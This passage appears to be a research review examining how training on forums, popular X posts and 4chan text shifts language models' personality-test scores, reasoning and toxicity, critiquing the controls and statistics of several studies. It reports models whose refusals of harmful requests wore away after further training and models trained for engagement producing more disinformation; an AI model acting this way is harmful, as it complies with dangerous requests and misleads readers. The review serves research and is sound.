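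Openness and conscientiousness scores vary more, with standard deviations of 0.15 compared with an expected 0.09, so the choice of corpus probably had some effect on these traits. The model trained on medical papers and Wikipedia scored highest on both, the one trained on legal documents scored lowest on openness, and the one trained on books and Wikipedia scored lowest on conscientiousness, so none of the extreme scores came from a model trained on forums.

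This estimate is rough. All the models took the same test, and if they tended to answer the same items in the same way, their errors would partly cancel and smaller differences could be real. But there was only one model per mix, so we don't know how much retraining on a different random sample of the same sources would change the scores.

### The missing control

Extraversion fell in all eleven models, from 3.33 to an average of 3.03. The most likely cause is the additional training itself, since old novels, court opinions, biomedical papers and programming forums have little in common but all produced the drop. Scores also tended to move towards the midpoint of 3. Of the retrained models' 55 scores, 37 were closer to it than the starting model's score on the same trait.

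Wang and colleagues did not train another copy on the same amount of ordinary web text as a control. A similar fall in that copy's extraversion, to about 3.0, would have shown that most of the drop had nothing to do with forums. The average of the eleven models is a rough substitute for this control. The Stack Exchange and GitHub model scores only 0.12 below that average in extraversion and 0.14 below it in agreeableness.

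Further training on almost any text lowered the models' extraversion scores, perhaps because it changed how they handle multiple-choice questions. All eleven models also did worse than the starting model on science and technology questions in both of Wang and colleagues' knowledge tests, which were multiple-choice too.

An invented example shows how this could look like a change of personality. Suppose 60% of the extraversion items count towards the trait and 40% count against it. A model that always picks "Moderately Accurate", whatever the statement, scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. If training makes it always pick the middle option instead, its score falls to 3.0. The model now appears less extraverted, although its answers never depended on the statements.

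Jiang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. By their rule, a model has an evident personality on a trait only if its score is well away from 3 and its answers vary little from item to item. Random answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41. GPT-NeoX, a base model with 20 billion parameters, scored between 2.98 and 3.05 with standard deviations of 1.34 to 1.41, so its answers looked almost random. Llama-3-8B wasn't much better before its extra training, with scores from 3.07 to 3.33 and standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44. (Jiang and colleagues didn't apply the rule very strictly. They credited GPT-3.5 with human-level consistency, although its answers varied more than random ones on four of the five traits in their shorter test.)

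The Stack Exchange and GitHub model answered more uniformly than the starting model, with standard deviations of 1.12 to 1.22. Its scores were all close to 3, so it may just have picked moderate options more often rather than begun to form a personality.

More uniform answers don't guarantee the right personality. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained five models on about 2,100 personal essays by people with known Big Five profiles. The training narrowed the spread of the models' questionnaire answers by roughly 15 to 33%. They then asked each model to take on all 32 combinations of high and low on the five traits. The best result was three correct profiles, where guessing would get one, and a Gemma model with no essay training also got three. The essays averaged about 770 words and were largely about the writers' own lives. If they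 don't teach a model someone's full profile, tens of millions of words of posts about software bugs probably wouldn't either.

### Does corrective talk make a model less agreeable?

Wang and colleagues go further than reporting scores. They argue that the language of a corpus causes the personality of the model, and that developers could therefore choose a personality by choosing text. To find the cause, they took 200,000 tokens from each mix and computed five measures:

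- the share of sentences that are commands, such as "Fix the syntax error"
- the variety of vocabulary, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- the average length of a sentence
- how much the sentiment swings from one sentence to another, according to a program that rates sentences from negative to positive
- detachment, which is how far words like "it" and "they" outnumber words like "I", "we" and "you".

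They paired each measure with a trait. Commands should make a model assertive and so more extraverted, for example, and swings in sentiment should make it neurotic. Their paper illustrates these ideas with individual models but doesn't give the correlations across all eleven. We can calculate them from the published tables:

| Measure of the corpus | Trait | Predicted direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
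| Commands | Extraversion | Positive | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | Positive | −0.13 |
| Sentence length | Conscientiousness | Positive | +0.34 |
| Swings in sentiment | Neuroticism | Positive | −0.32 |
| Detachment | Agreeableness | Negative | −0.09 |

With only eleven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the five correlations does, and three have the opposite sign to the one predicted. The claim in the paper's introduction that commands drive extraversion is especially poorly supported. The mathematics mix had by far the most commands, at 12% of sentences, and its model scored 2.99 on extraversion. The books had the largest swings in sentiment, and the model trained on them scored lowest on neuroticism.

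Wang and colleagues argue that forum talk in the Stack Exchange and GitHub mix is mostly transactional and corrective, along the lines of "You have a syntax error", and that it moves between frustration and relief as people solve problems. The text is full of "I" and "you", and they think a model trained on it learns to use these pronouns without the social niceties, which makes it less agreeable and less extraverted.

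This is a plausible description of Stack Exchange. But the mix with Enron email also contains Stack Exchange, has slightly more personal pronouns by the same measure, and has almost as large swings in sentiment (0.214 against 0.233). By the same reasoning, its model should have become disagreeable too, yet its agreeableness was 3.08, practically the same as the starting model's. The low extraversion might not come from the forums either. Both models that scored 2.91 had trained on GitHub, and the model trained on both forums but not GitHub scored 3.10. Perhaps training on a lot of code makes a model answer less sociably, although a difference of 0.19 could also be chance.

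With five measures, five traits and only eleven corpora, it's easy to find some combination of measures that explains any one model's scores after the fact. A proper test would change only the tone of the training text. For example, researchers could have a language model rewrite Stack Exchange answers in a warmer voice, train one copy of a model on the originals and another on the rewrites, and compare how agreeable the two copies are. If they were equally agreeable, corrective talk would not be the explanation.

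### What a personality test can show about a model

Even if a better-controlled experiment found the same drop in extraversion, we would still need to know whether the score means anything. Researchers measure a model's personality in three main ways: they ask it to describe itself, ask it to choose what to do in a described situation, or run a classifier over text it writes.

The problem with self-description is worst for base models, the kind that Wang and colleagues tested. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They varied the prompts in 1,250 ways, mainly by adding short biographies and rewording the instructions. A biography that made a model look extraverted on one questionnaire should have done the same on the other, but this did not hold for base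 models. The average correlation between the two tests was −0.01, −0.01 and 0.00 for the three sizes of the Llama 2 base model. The chat versions of the same models reached 0.59, 0.82 and 0.82, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

This study didn't include Llama 3, and it tested whether scores move together when the prompt changes, which isn't quite the same as testing whether a model's average score is meaningful. Still, the largest Llama 2 base model, with 70 billion parameters, failed completely, so there is little reason to trust the scores of a model with eight billion. Base models show a corpus's effect on a persona most directly, but they can't fill in a questionnaire coherently. Assistants can, but their post-training may have hidden that effect.

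A model's answers can also be coherent without matching its behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) avoided the objection that questionnaires for people don't suit machines by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but when 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-reports.

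Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40. Wang and colleagues suspect that extraversion in a model is largely a matter of how much it writes. If so, the drop in extraversion might mean that the retrained models would give shorter answers. Wang and colleagues didn't report the length of the models' answers, so this is a guess.

Scenario tests try to get closer to behaviour. The best known is TRAIT, from *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). Its developers had GPT-4 expand 71 items from human questionnaires into 1,600 detailed descriptions, and then into concrete situations. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" became a preference for sociable hobbies over quiet ones, and then a question about whether to invite friends on a walk meant to clear your mind. According to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), the test has 8,000 questions, and psychologists who checked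 200 of them judged 97.5% accurate. Researchers have also given TRAIT to models trained on popular posts from X.

A scenario test can show which option a model prefers when the trade-off is explicit, and it is harder to pass by agreeing with flattering adjectives. It still can't show what the model would do unprompted, because the situation is hypothetical. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned self-description statements into scenarios and tested 25 models on both. The models' self-descriptions poorly predicted their choices in the scenarios. For instance, a model might agree that it tends to put other people's views first, then advise against doing so when the other person's view would cause harm. That can be good judgement, but it means the two kinds of test aren't interchangeable.

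Classifiers avoid the problem of multiple-choice questions. They work on any text, including a base model's rambling output, and they measure roughly what a reader would notice. But they can't easily separate a trait from the situation. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), researchers told models to act high or low on each Big Five trait, then ran a classifier over their conversations. It separated the high and low versions clearly in icebreaker conversations but much less well in negotiations. A classifier might therefore rate a forum-trained model as unsociable just because it keeps talking about code.

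Text is also a weak guide to people's self-reported personality traits. *FACET* (2026) predicted these traits for 1,332 people from interviews about their lives, accounting for 33% of the variation in openness but less than 1% in neuroticism. This matters less here because we care about the persona the text displays. But if a classifier was trained on people's questionnaire scores, its neuroticism ratings may mean very little.

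### Comparing a model with its own training text

A classifier can also score a corpus and a model on the same scale. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) made an early attempt at this in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*. Their classifier was a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another. It estimated whether each passage was more "characterized by extraversion" or by introversion. They did the same for the other traits and converted the results to a scale from 1 to 5.

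They applied it to GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI, and to WebText, the collection of web pages that GPT-2 learned from. They used a held-out portion of WebText because OpenAI never released the training text. When GPT-2 wrote with no prompt, the distribution of its scores nearly matched WebText's, with distances ranging from 0.03 for openness to 0.10 for agreeableness. But when they prompted GPT-2 with statements from a personality questionnaire, the distance for extraversion rose from 0.05 to 0.63.

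Karra and colleagues' examples suggest that GPT-2's personality scores on prompted text depend heavily on the statements in the questionnaire, because the model continues each self-description as the same person plausibly would. Given "I don't talk a lot", GPT-2 continued that it was "more of an introvert", and given "I am full of ideas", it described itself as very creative. Karra and colleagues regard prompted text as the better guide to the model's personality, reasoning that most of WebText is factual and unprompted text therefore reveals little. The unprompted result is more informative about a default persona, however, and it agrees with Mansour and Heckel's finding that base models reproduce the mix of sources in their training text.

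Even so, the close match may partly reflect an imprecise classifier. It gave most whole documents a score near 3, which is why Karra and colleagues split the corpus into sentences and short paragraphs. Its scores also depended on how they divided the text. Scoring only the first sentence of GPT-2's prompted replies, instead of the whole reply, shifted the distribution for openness by 0.59, more than twenty times the gap between GPT-2's unprompted text and WebText on the same trait.

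### Better controls, but for ability

*Register Always Matters*, by Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), is the best-controlled study of how register affects a model, though it didn't measure personality. They used a classifier to sort web pages into registers such as news, opinion, instructions and forum discussion. For each register, they trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as much text as each of the Llama models received. They also trained a model on a random sample of all the registers, the kind of control that Wang and colleagues lacked.

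On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the mixed model beat nearly all the single-register models. Opinion pieces were surprisingly good training text, while forum discussion and news did poorly. When Myntti and colleagues added forum discussion to their best combinations of registers, average performance fell. They suggest that forum text may harm these abilities, or may just take up space that more useful text could have filled.

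We can't tell from these results whether the forum model was ruder than the news model, since a model can answer science questions badly and still be polite. But the results could affect personas indirectly. If developers use tests like these to choose training text, they will include fewer forum threads, and base models will be trained on less of whatever persona those threads display.

We could combine this design with a personality test, but small base models would struggle with the questions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a practical way round this in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI, and kept an unaltered mix as the baseline. Near the end of pretraining, they added a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice to every model to familiarise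 it with the format. They also asked each question in eight ways, using four wordings and putting the answers in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position. Along with their main tests, they gave the models the personality test TRAIT.

The same approach would work for Stack Exchange or LinkedIn, but it requires a lot of computing. Each model took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

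An easier addition would be to measure the models' writing directly. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) count 67 grammatical and lexical features in text by people and by models, one register at a time. They then compare the distance between the two sets of texts with the distance between two random samples of human text. None of the seven assistants they tested matched human writing in any of five registers. Applied to the Llama models, the same method could show whether training on Stack Exchange moved their ordinary answers closer to the way people write there. It would detect a change of style that a questionnaire misses, but it couldn't show whether the model had also become less willing to agree with people.

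## Models trained on popular posts from X

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same models on different kinds of posts from X and compared their personality scores. Their paper, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, mainly tests whether trivial online content damages language models, as it is popularly thought to damage people's minds. Besides personality, they tested reasoning, safety and the handling of long documents.

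Xing and colleagues started with four models that had already been through post-training: Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each copy on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, going through the posts three times. Wang and colleagues had trained each of their Llama models on more than fifty times as much text. Because training on raw posts makes a model worse at following instructions, Xing and colleagues then briefly post-trained every copy on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. They trained the starting models on the same examples, so Alpaca alone can't explain why the copies differ from them.

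### Two definitions of junk

Xing and colleagues selected "junk" posts in two ways. The first used only length and popularity, regardless of content. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 of these responses. The second used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort posts into junk and high quality, and compared the two groups. They instructed the model to treat conspiracy theories, clickbait and "superficial lifestyle content that flaunts personal success", among other things, as junk. Its labels matched human judgements 76% of the time.

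The posts came from a public collection that the paper dates to 2010. That date is probably wrong, since Twitter only introduced quotes in 2015 and the posts appear to date from 2021 to 2023.

The long posts are an unusual control group. A token is about four characters of ordinary English, so a post at Twitter's usual limit of 280 characters has around 70 tokens. Only 1.3% of the posts in the collection have more than 100. About 14% of the long posts were exact duplicates of others, compared with 5% of the short popular posts. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 0.3% of the text in the long posts and 1.2% in the short popular ones. Many of the long posts could be adverts or automated messages, in which case the comparison is partly between people's posts and spam.

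### Llama's trait scores

The personality test was TRAIT, which uses scenarios to measure the Big Five and three "dark" traits: psychopathy (which includes low empathy and impulsiveness), narcissism and Machiavellianism. A score is roughly the percentage of answers that show the trait. Two of the four options for each question show it, so random guessing would score about 50. The questions don't mention X, so the test measures the default persona.

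| Trait | Starting model | Long posts | Short popular posts | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Neuroticism | 33.5 | 24.2 | 28.7 | 26.4 | 22.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
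| Openness | 52.5 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 56.5 | 73.2 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 |

After training on short popular posts, Llama went from almost never giving a psychopathic answer to giving one about three-quarters of the time. It was also much more narcissistic and less agreeable than the copy trained on long posts.

But training on the long posts alone raised psychopathy from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise. It also accounted for nearly all of the increase in openness and most of the increase in extraversion. Even the high-quality posts raised psychopathy to 25.8. Anyone who compared the starting model only with the copy trained on popular posts would blame popularity for changes that other posts from X also produce.

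The scores for narcissism (47.0) and extraversion (54.1) are both close to 50, so they may have moved because the model was guessing more often. But guessing can't explain a psychopathy score of 75.7. It also doesn't fit the conscientiousness score, which stayed near 90 and would have drifted towards 50 too if the model's answers no longer depended on the questions.

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on mixtures of short popular posts and long posts. If popular posts cause a trait, a larger share of them should usually produce a higher score. The paper reports two sets of results, one in the main text and one in an appendix:

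| Share of short popular posts | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (main text) | 33.5 | 30.0 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 75.7 |
| Psychopathy (appendix) | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Reasoning (main text) | 74.9 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 57.2 |
| Reasoning (appendix) | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |

Reasoning scores fall steadily in both sets of results, but psychopathy scores vary erratically. For the half-and-half mixture, the two psychopathy scores differ by 28 points and the two reasoning scores by only one. The paper presents the appendix as a fuller version of the same results, so the two sets should match. They differ only for models trained on some long posts, so perhaps the researchers drew a new sample of long posts and retrained those models. Llama's psychopathy score can apparently change by tens of points even when the share of popular posts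 stays the same. The score varied even less regularly with the share of low-quality posts. It was 25.8 with none, 9.3 when they made up 80% of the mixture, and 46.1 at 100%.

### The Qwen models hardly changed

The large rise in psychopathy occurred mostly in Llama. The next table gives each model's score after training on short popular posts minus its score after training on long posts.

| Model | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Agreeableness |
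|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +36.0 | +25.1 | −11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +7.8 | +10.1 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.3 | +7.9 | −2.6 |

The abstract of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* lists psychopathy among the traits that junk data inflates, based on an average over four models. Llama accounts for nearly four-fifths of that average rise. Qwen2.5 7B gave psychopathic answers to about 1% of the questions even after training on nothing but short popular posts. Qwen3 4B's psychopathy score fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after the same training, but the drop is probably an artefact. Before the training, the model scored between 43 and 56 on five of the eight traits, which looks a lot like guessing, and almost any further training seems to have made it answer the questions properly.

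The drop in agreeableness is smaller but more consistent, occurring in all four models. With about 1,000 questions per trait, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points from sampling alone, so none of the three Qwen drops is strong evidence on its own. If popular posts had no effect, agreeableness would still fall in all four models one time in sixteen. This is weak evidence that popular posts make models slightly less agreeable, but it's the experiment's best evidence of an effect that isn't specific to Llama.

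### Learning to answer briefly

Much of the damage to reasoning seems to come from the models' habit of skipping reasoning steps. Xing and colleagues gave the models ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and told them to think step by step. Llama got 72.1% right after training on long posts and 57.2% after training on short popular ones. The gap was much smaller (46.2% against 41.6%) when the model didn't have to write out its reasoning.

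GPT-4o-mini then classified the wrong answers. The copy trained on short popular posts got 501 questions wrong, and 75% of those answers contained no reasoning. Another copy, trained on posts chosen only for being short, got 402 wrong, and 30% of those answers contained no reasoning. Popular posts may encourage answering without reasoning more than short posts in general do, because they so often state a conclusion and stop. A model could pick up this habit from X without becoming any nastier. Of the three possible outcomes of training on a platform, this would be closer to learning a surface style than to learning a persona, though it affects how the model solves problems.

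Two more copies of Llama help show how much of this is due to popularity. One was trained on C4, a standard collection of web pages, and the other on randomly chosen posts from X, each with the same number of tokens as before. They scored 66.6% and 66.8% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 77.2% for the starting model. Ordinary posts from X were therefore no worse for reasoning than ordinary web pages, and the C4 copy lost about half as much accuracy as the copy trained on short popular posts. On a test of finding and combining information in long documents, however, the C4 copy scored 90.3, the copy trained on random posts 76.4, and the copy trained on short popular posts 71.0, so most of the harm occurred even with randomly chosen posts.

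However, brevity doesn't explain the trait scores, because TRAIT only requires a model to choose an option, and a short answer can be as kind as a long one.

### Losing earlier safety training

A better explanation for most of the trait changes is that the new training wore away the character that Meta's post-training had given Llama. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, but further training can easily weaken those refusals by accident. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the starting model's risk score was 61.4 out of 100, where higher means more compliant. Training on long posts raised the score to 68.0, less than the 75.2 reached after training on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. The score rose to 83.1 after random posts from X and 88.8 after short popular posts.

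The Alpaca examples may have caused some of the damage. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers taught a model to refuse harmful instructions, then trained it on between 1,000 and 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The more examples they used, the more harmful its answers became, although the effect levelled off at the upper end. If Llama reacts similarly, the 5,000 examples that Xing and colleagues gave every copy, including the starting model, would have weakened its refusals before or after anything it learned from X.

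The trait changes also suggest that the model was losing its post-training. Using the same test, *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* found that post-training lowers openness, extraversion and the three dark traits, and raises agreeableness and conscientiousness. Training Llama on short popular posts reversed six of these seven changes and left conscientiousness roughly where it was. Losing post-training would explain the rise in openness, while it's hard to see why viral tweets would teach a model to be open to new experiences.

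This explanation doesn't fit a few of the models. The Llama copy trained on 80% low-quality posts had a risk score of 89.8, slightly worse than that of the copy trained on short popular posts, yet its psychopathy score was only 9.3. The smallest Qwen model's risk score rose from 71.2 with long posts to 88.0 with short popular ones, while its psychopathy score reached only 12.2. Evidently, a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still choose the considerate option on a personality test.

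Xing and colleagues also selected posts by length alone and by popularity alone, which gives a rough idea of which one weakens refusals. Each figure is the difference in Llama's score between junk and the matching control:

| Junk selected by | Reasoning | Long documents | Risk on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short length | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −17.6 | −19.5 | +11.2 |

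Popularity harmed reasoning more than short length did, but short length harmed safety far more. (The last row uses the main text's control scores. With the appendix's, the increase in risk is 20.8.) If the dark traits come from the loss of safety training, the shortness of the posts may contribute more to them than whatever made the posts popular. Xing and colleagues don't give trait scores for these copies, so we don't know.

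### Learning how popular users write

At least in Llama, a gap remains between the effects of training on short popular posts and on long posts that a persona could explain. The popular posts were angrier, more insulting and more self-centred, according to automatic classifiers and a count of first-person pronouns. Their average negative sentiment was 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.058 for long posts. A model that picked up this tone might well score higher on narcissism and lower on agreeableness, as Llama did and as the persona selection model would predict.

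The results for low-quality posts do not fit the idea that models simply absorb the self-presentation of the people they train on. These posts too were more toxic, insulting, angry and self-centred than the high-quality posts, and they were meant to include people flaunting their success and their holidays. Yet the Llama copy trained on them was slightly less narcissistic than the one trained on high-quality posts (20.9 against 24.2) and considerably more agreeable (82.0 against 70.6). Xing and colleagues accordingly describe the tone of the posts as only a possible explanation for the trait scores.

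A post's popularity also depends on who wrote it. A dull post by a celebrity can get more likes than a witty one by someone unknown. Choosing popular posts therefore selects for both writing that readers like and people who were already famous. Twitter's ranking, which favoured angry tweets in Milli and colleagues' experiment, would also have affected which posts people saw and could like.

Personality tests of the copies trained on C4 and on random posts from X could do much to explain the rise in psychopathy scores. A score of around 40 after C4 would mean that the rise seen with long posts has nothing to do with X. A score of around 75 after random posts would mean that popularity isn't the cause either. The paper reports these two copies' results for reasoning, long documents and safety, but not for personality. It also doesn't compare how the trained models write, so a reader can't check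 whether the Llama with the high psychopathy score is unpleasant to talk to.

### Attempts at repair

Further training did not fully undo the harm. Xing and colleagues took the Llama copy trained on short popular posts and trained it on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, a full set with almost five times as many tokens as the posts. They also tried training it on up to 1.2 million tokens of long posts, followed by instruction tuning. The Alpaca examples helped more, but the best repaired models still scored 17.3 points worse than the starting model on reasoning, 9 points worse on long documents, and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests.

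They conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, but their comparison with the original Llama is demanding. Training on long posts also lowered Llama's scores, by about five points in reasoning and four on long documents, so even a perfect repair of the damage done by *popularity* would have left a gap. Alpaca was not a promising way to restore safety either, because it consists of ordinary instructions with no particular emphasis on refusing dangerous ones. Retraining the model on examples of refusals would have been a fairer test.

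Asking the model to correct its own answers made it more likely to show its reasoning but even less accurate. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini criticized the answers instead, errors fell a lot, and after six rounds the model skipped reasoning about as rarely as the starting model did. The model may still have had the ability, or GPT-4o-mini may just have been pointing out its mistakes.

None of the reported repairs concern personality, so it is unknown whether Llama's psychopathy score would come down again. The training settings also matter. When the researchers made each adjustment to the model's internal numbers a tenth as large, the gap on long documents between copies trained on long and short popular posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. When they made each adjustment ten times its original size, even the copy trained on long posts scored only 40.3. The 70-billion-parameter version of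 Llama 3 also fell five points on ARC-Challenge, so a larger model isn't immune, but the researchers trained no large control model.

### Other experiments on social media and engagement

No independent group seems to have repeated the trait experiment. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether the damage is specific to one site. The researchers trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on posts from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts, and other copies on an equal number of Reddit posts. The starting model scored 36.6% on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. With increasingly intensive training, the Moltbook copies scored 23.1%, 21.2% and 18.7%, and the Reddit copies scored between 20.9% and 21.4%.

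Moltbook and Reddit don't have much of a persona in common. Moltbook is oddly pleasant. Anger was the main emotion in only 0.03% of its posts, and curiosity was the most common one after neutral. If a site's tone determined the effect, training on Moltbook should have had a different effect from training on Reddit. A fall in truthfulness could therefore be a general result of training an assistant on social media posts. The same worry applies to X because the C4 trait scores are missing.

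Other researchers have trained models to win approval, rather than training them on posts that were already popular. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models, Qwen and Llama, write social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who chose between pairs of posts, and El and Zou trained each model on its winning posts. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% or 4.8%, depending on the training method. The abstract reports this as a rise of up to 188.6%. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 6.6% or 5.5%. The model family made a large difference, as it did with posts from X, but here Qwen was the one that got worse. The test also used social media posts, so it doesn't show whether the models changed on other tasks.

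Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, used real people's votes to train a small model to predict which Reddit comments would do well relative to the comment they replied to. Its predictions were right 71% of the time. They then used these predictions as a reward for six other models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In one version, the models replied to ordinary chat messages, and in the other, to Reddit conversations. Both versions rewarded replies that Redditors would probably upvote, but only the second exposed the models to Reddit's own language.

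With ordinary chat, the reward tended to make the models less toxic. Falcon-7B's toxicity score fell from 0.068 to 0.038, though Llama 8B's barely moved. With Reddit conversations, toxicity was as likely to rise as to fall, and Falcon-7B's score rose to 0.078. Rewarding a model for pleasing Redditors therefore doesn't by itself produce the contemptuous persona that people associate with social media. The increases in some models seem to have come from the conversations. Truthfulness declined in both versions, and Scott and Roberts suspect the votes are the cause, since a comment can be popular without being right.

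## Models trained on 4chan

Xing and colleagues trained finished assistants on posts from X, so it is hard to tell which changes came from learning the posts and which from forgetting earlier training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by mixing 4chan posts into the pretraining data. The posts made their base models more toxic, but they also made the toxicity easier to remove. After most kinds of detoxification, the models trained on 4chan posts were less toxic than those that weren't.

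Li and colleagues used the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, the collection of filtered web pages that Xing and colleagues also used. For some models, they added 4chan posts until these made up 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the data, though the published token counts imply that the highest share was nearer 22%. Because they kept all the web pages, a shortage of ordinary text can't explain the results. They trained two models with different random seeds for each mixture.

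The posts date from 2016 to 2019 and come from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which has a different subject and reputation from /b/, the random board that Bernstein and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues describe the text as almost completely toxic, which seems exaggerated. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) scored 100,000 pairs of messages from the same collection with Perspective, a Google tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The messages averaged 0.19, while conversations generated by Google's Gemini averaged 0.14. An average over several categories of toxicity can hide some very high scores, but much of the writing on /pol/ is apparently fairly ordinary.

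### Why more toxic text could make toxicity easier to remove

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. A feature such as the text's toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. *Steering* means pushing the activations along or against such a direction while the model generates text.

Networks have to keep track of more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

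E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of two features, each scaled to length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because two features that point in exactly opposite directions are as hard to change separately as two that point in the same direction.

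If the directions for toxicity and informality have a cosine of 0.8, pushing a model ten units away from toxicity also pushes it eight units away from informality, so it becomes stiff as well as polite. With a cosine of 0.2, it would move only two units away from informality.

Rare features are likely to be more entangled. Confusing two features raises a network's loss only when it leads to a bad prediction. If toxic text is rare, toxicity can share a direction with another feature without raising the loss much. More toxic text increases the benefit of separating them.

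Li and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, where the directions of at least two features must have a cosine of 0.43 or more. The features came from three artificial sources of symbol sequences. The researchers varied how much data one source supplied and trained ten networks for each amount. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, which was still high at about 0.8.

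In the billion-parameter models, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a small part of the network's activations whether a text is toxic. They trained one for each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. On average, the probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model with the most 4chan text than in the model with none. The difference is small, and the heads of one network aren't independent of each other, so the result is weak evidence about how another pair of networks would differ. The probes also didn't measure entanglement. They tested only whether toxicity can be read from the activations, and it could be just as readable while overlapping heavily with slang or politics.

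### The reversal

To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, then scored the continuations with Perspective, this time on a scale from 0 to 100. ToxiGen contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, while RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that GPT-2 tends to continue with toxic text.

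They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was to put an instruction to be respectful and unbiased before the prompt. Another was to steer 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also post-trained models on example answers and sometimes followed this with preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to write the better one.

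| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
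| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with every treatment in the table it was less toxic. Among the weaker treatments, weak steering produced the largest gap, cutting the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean model.

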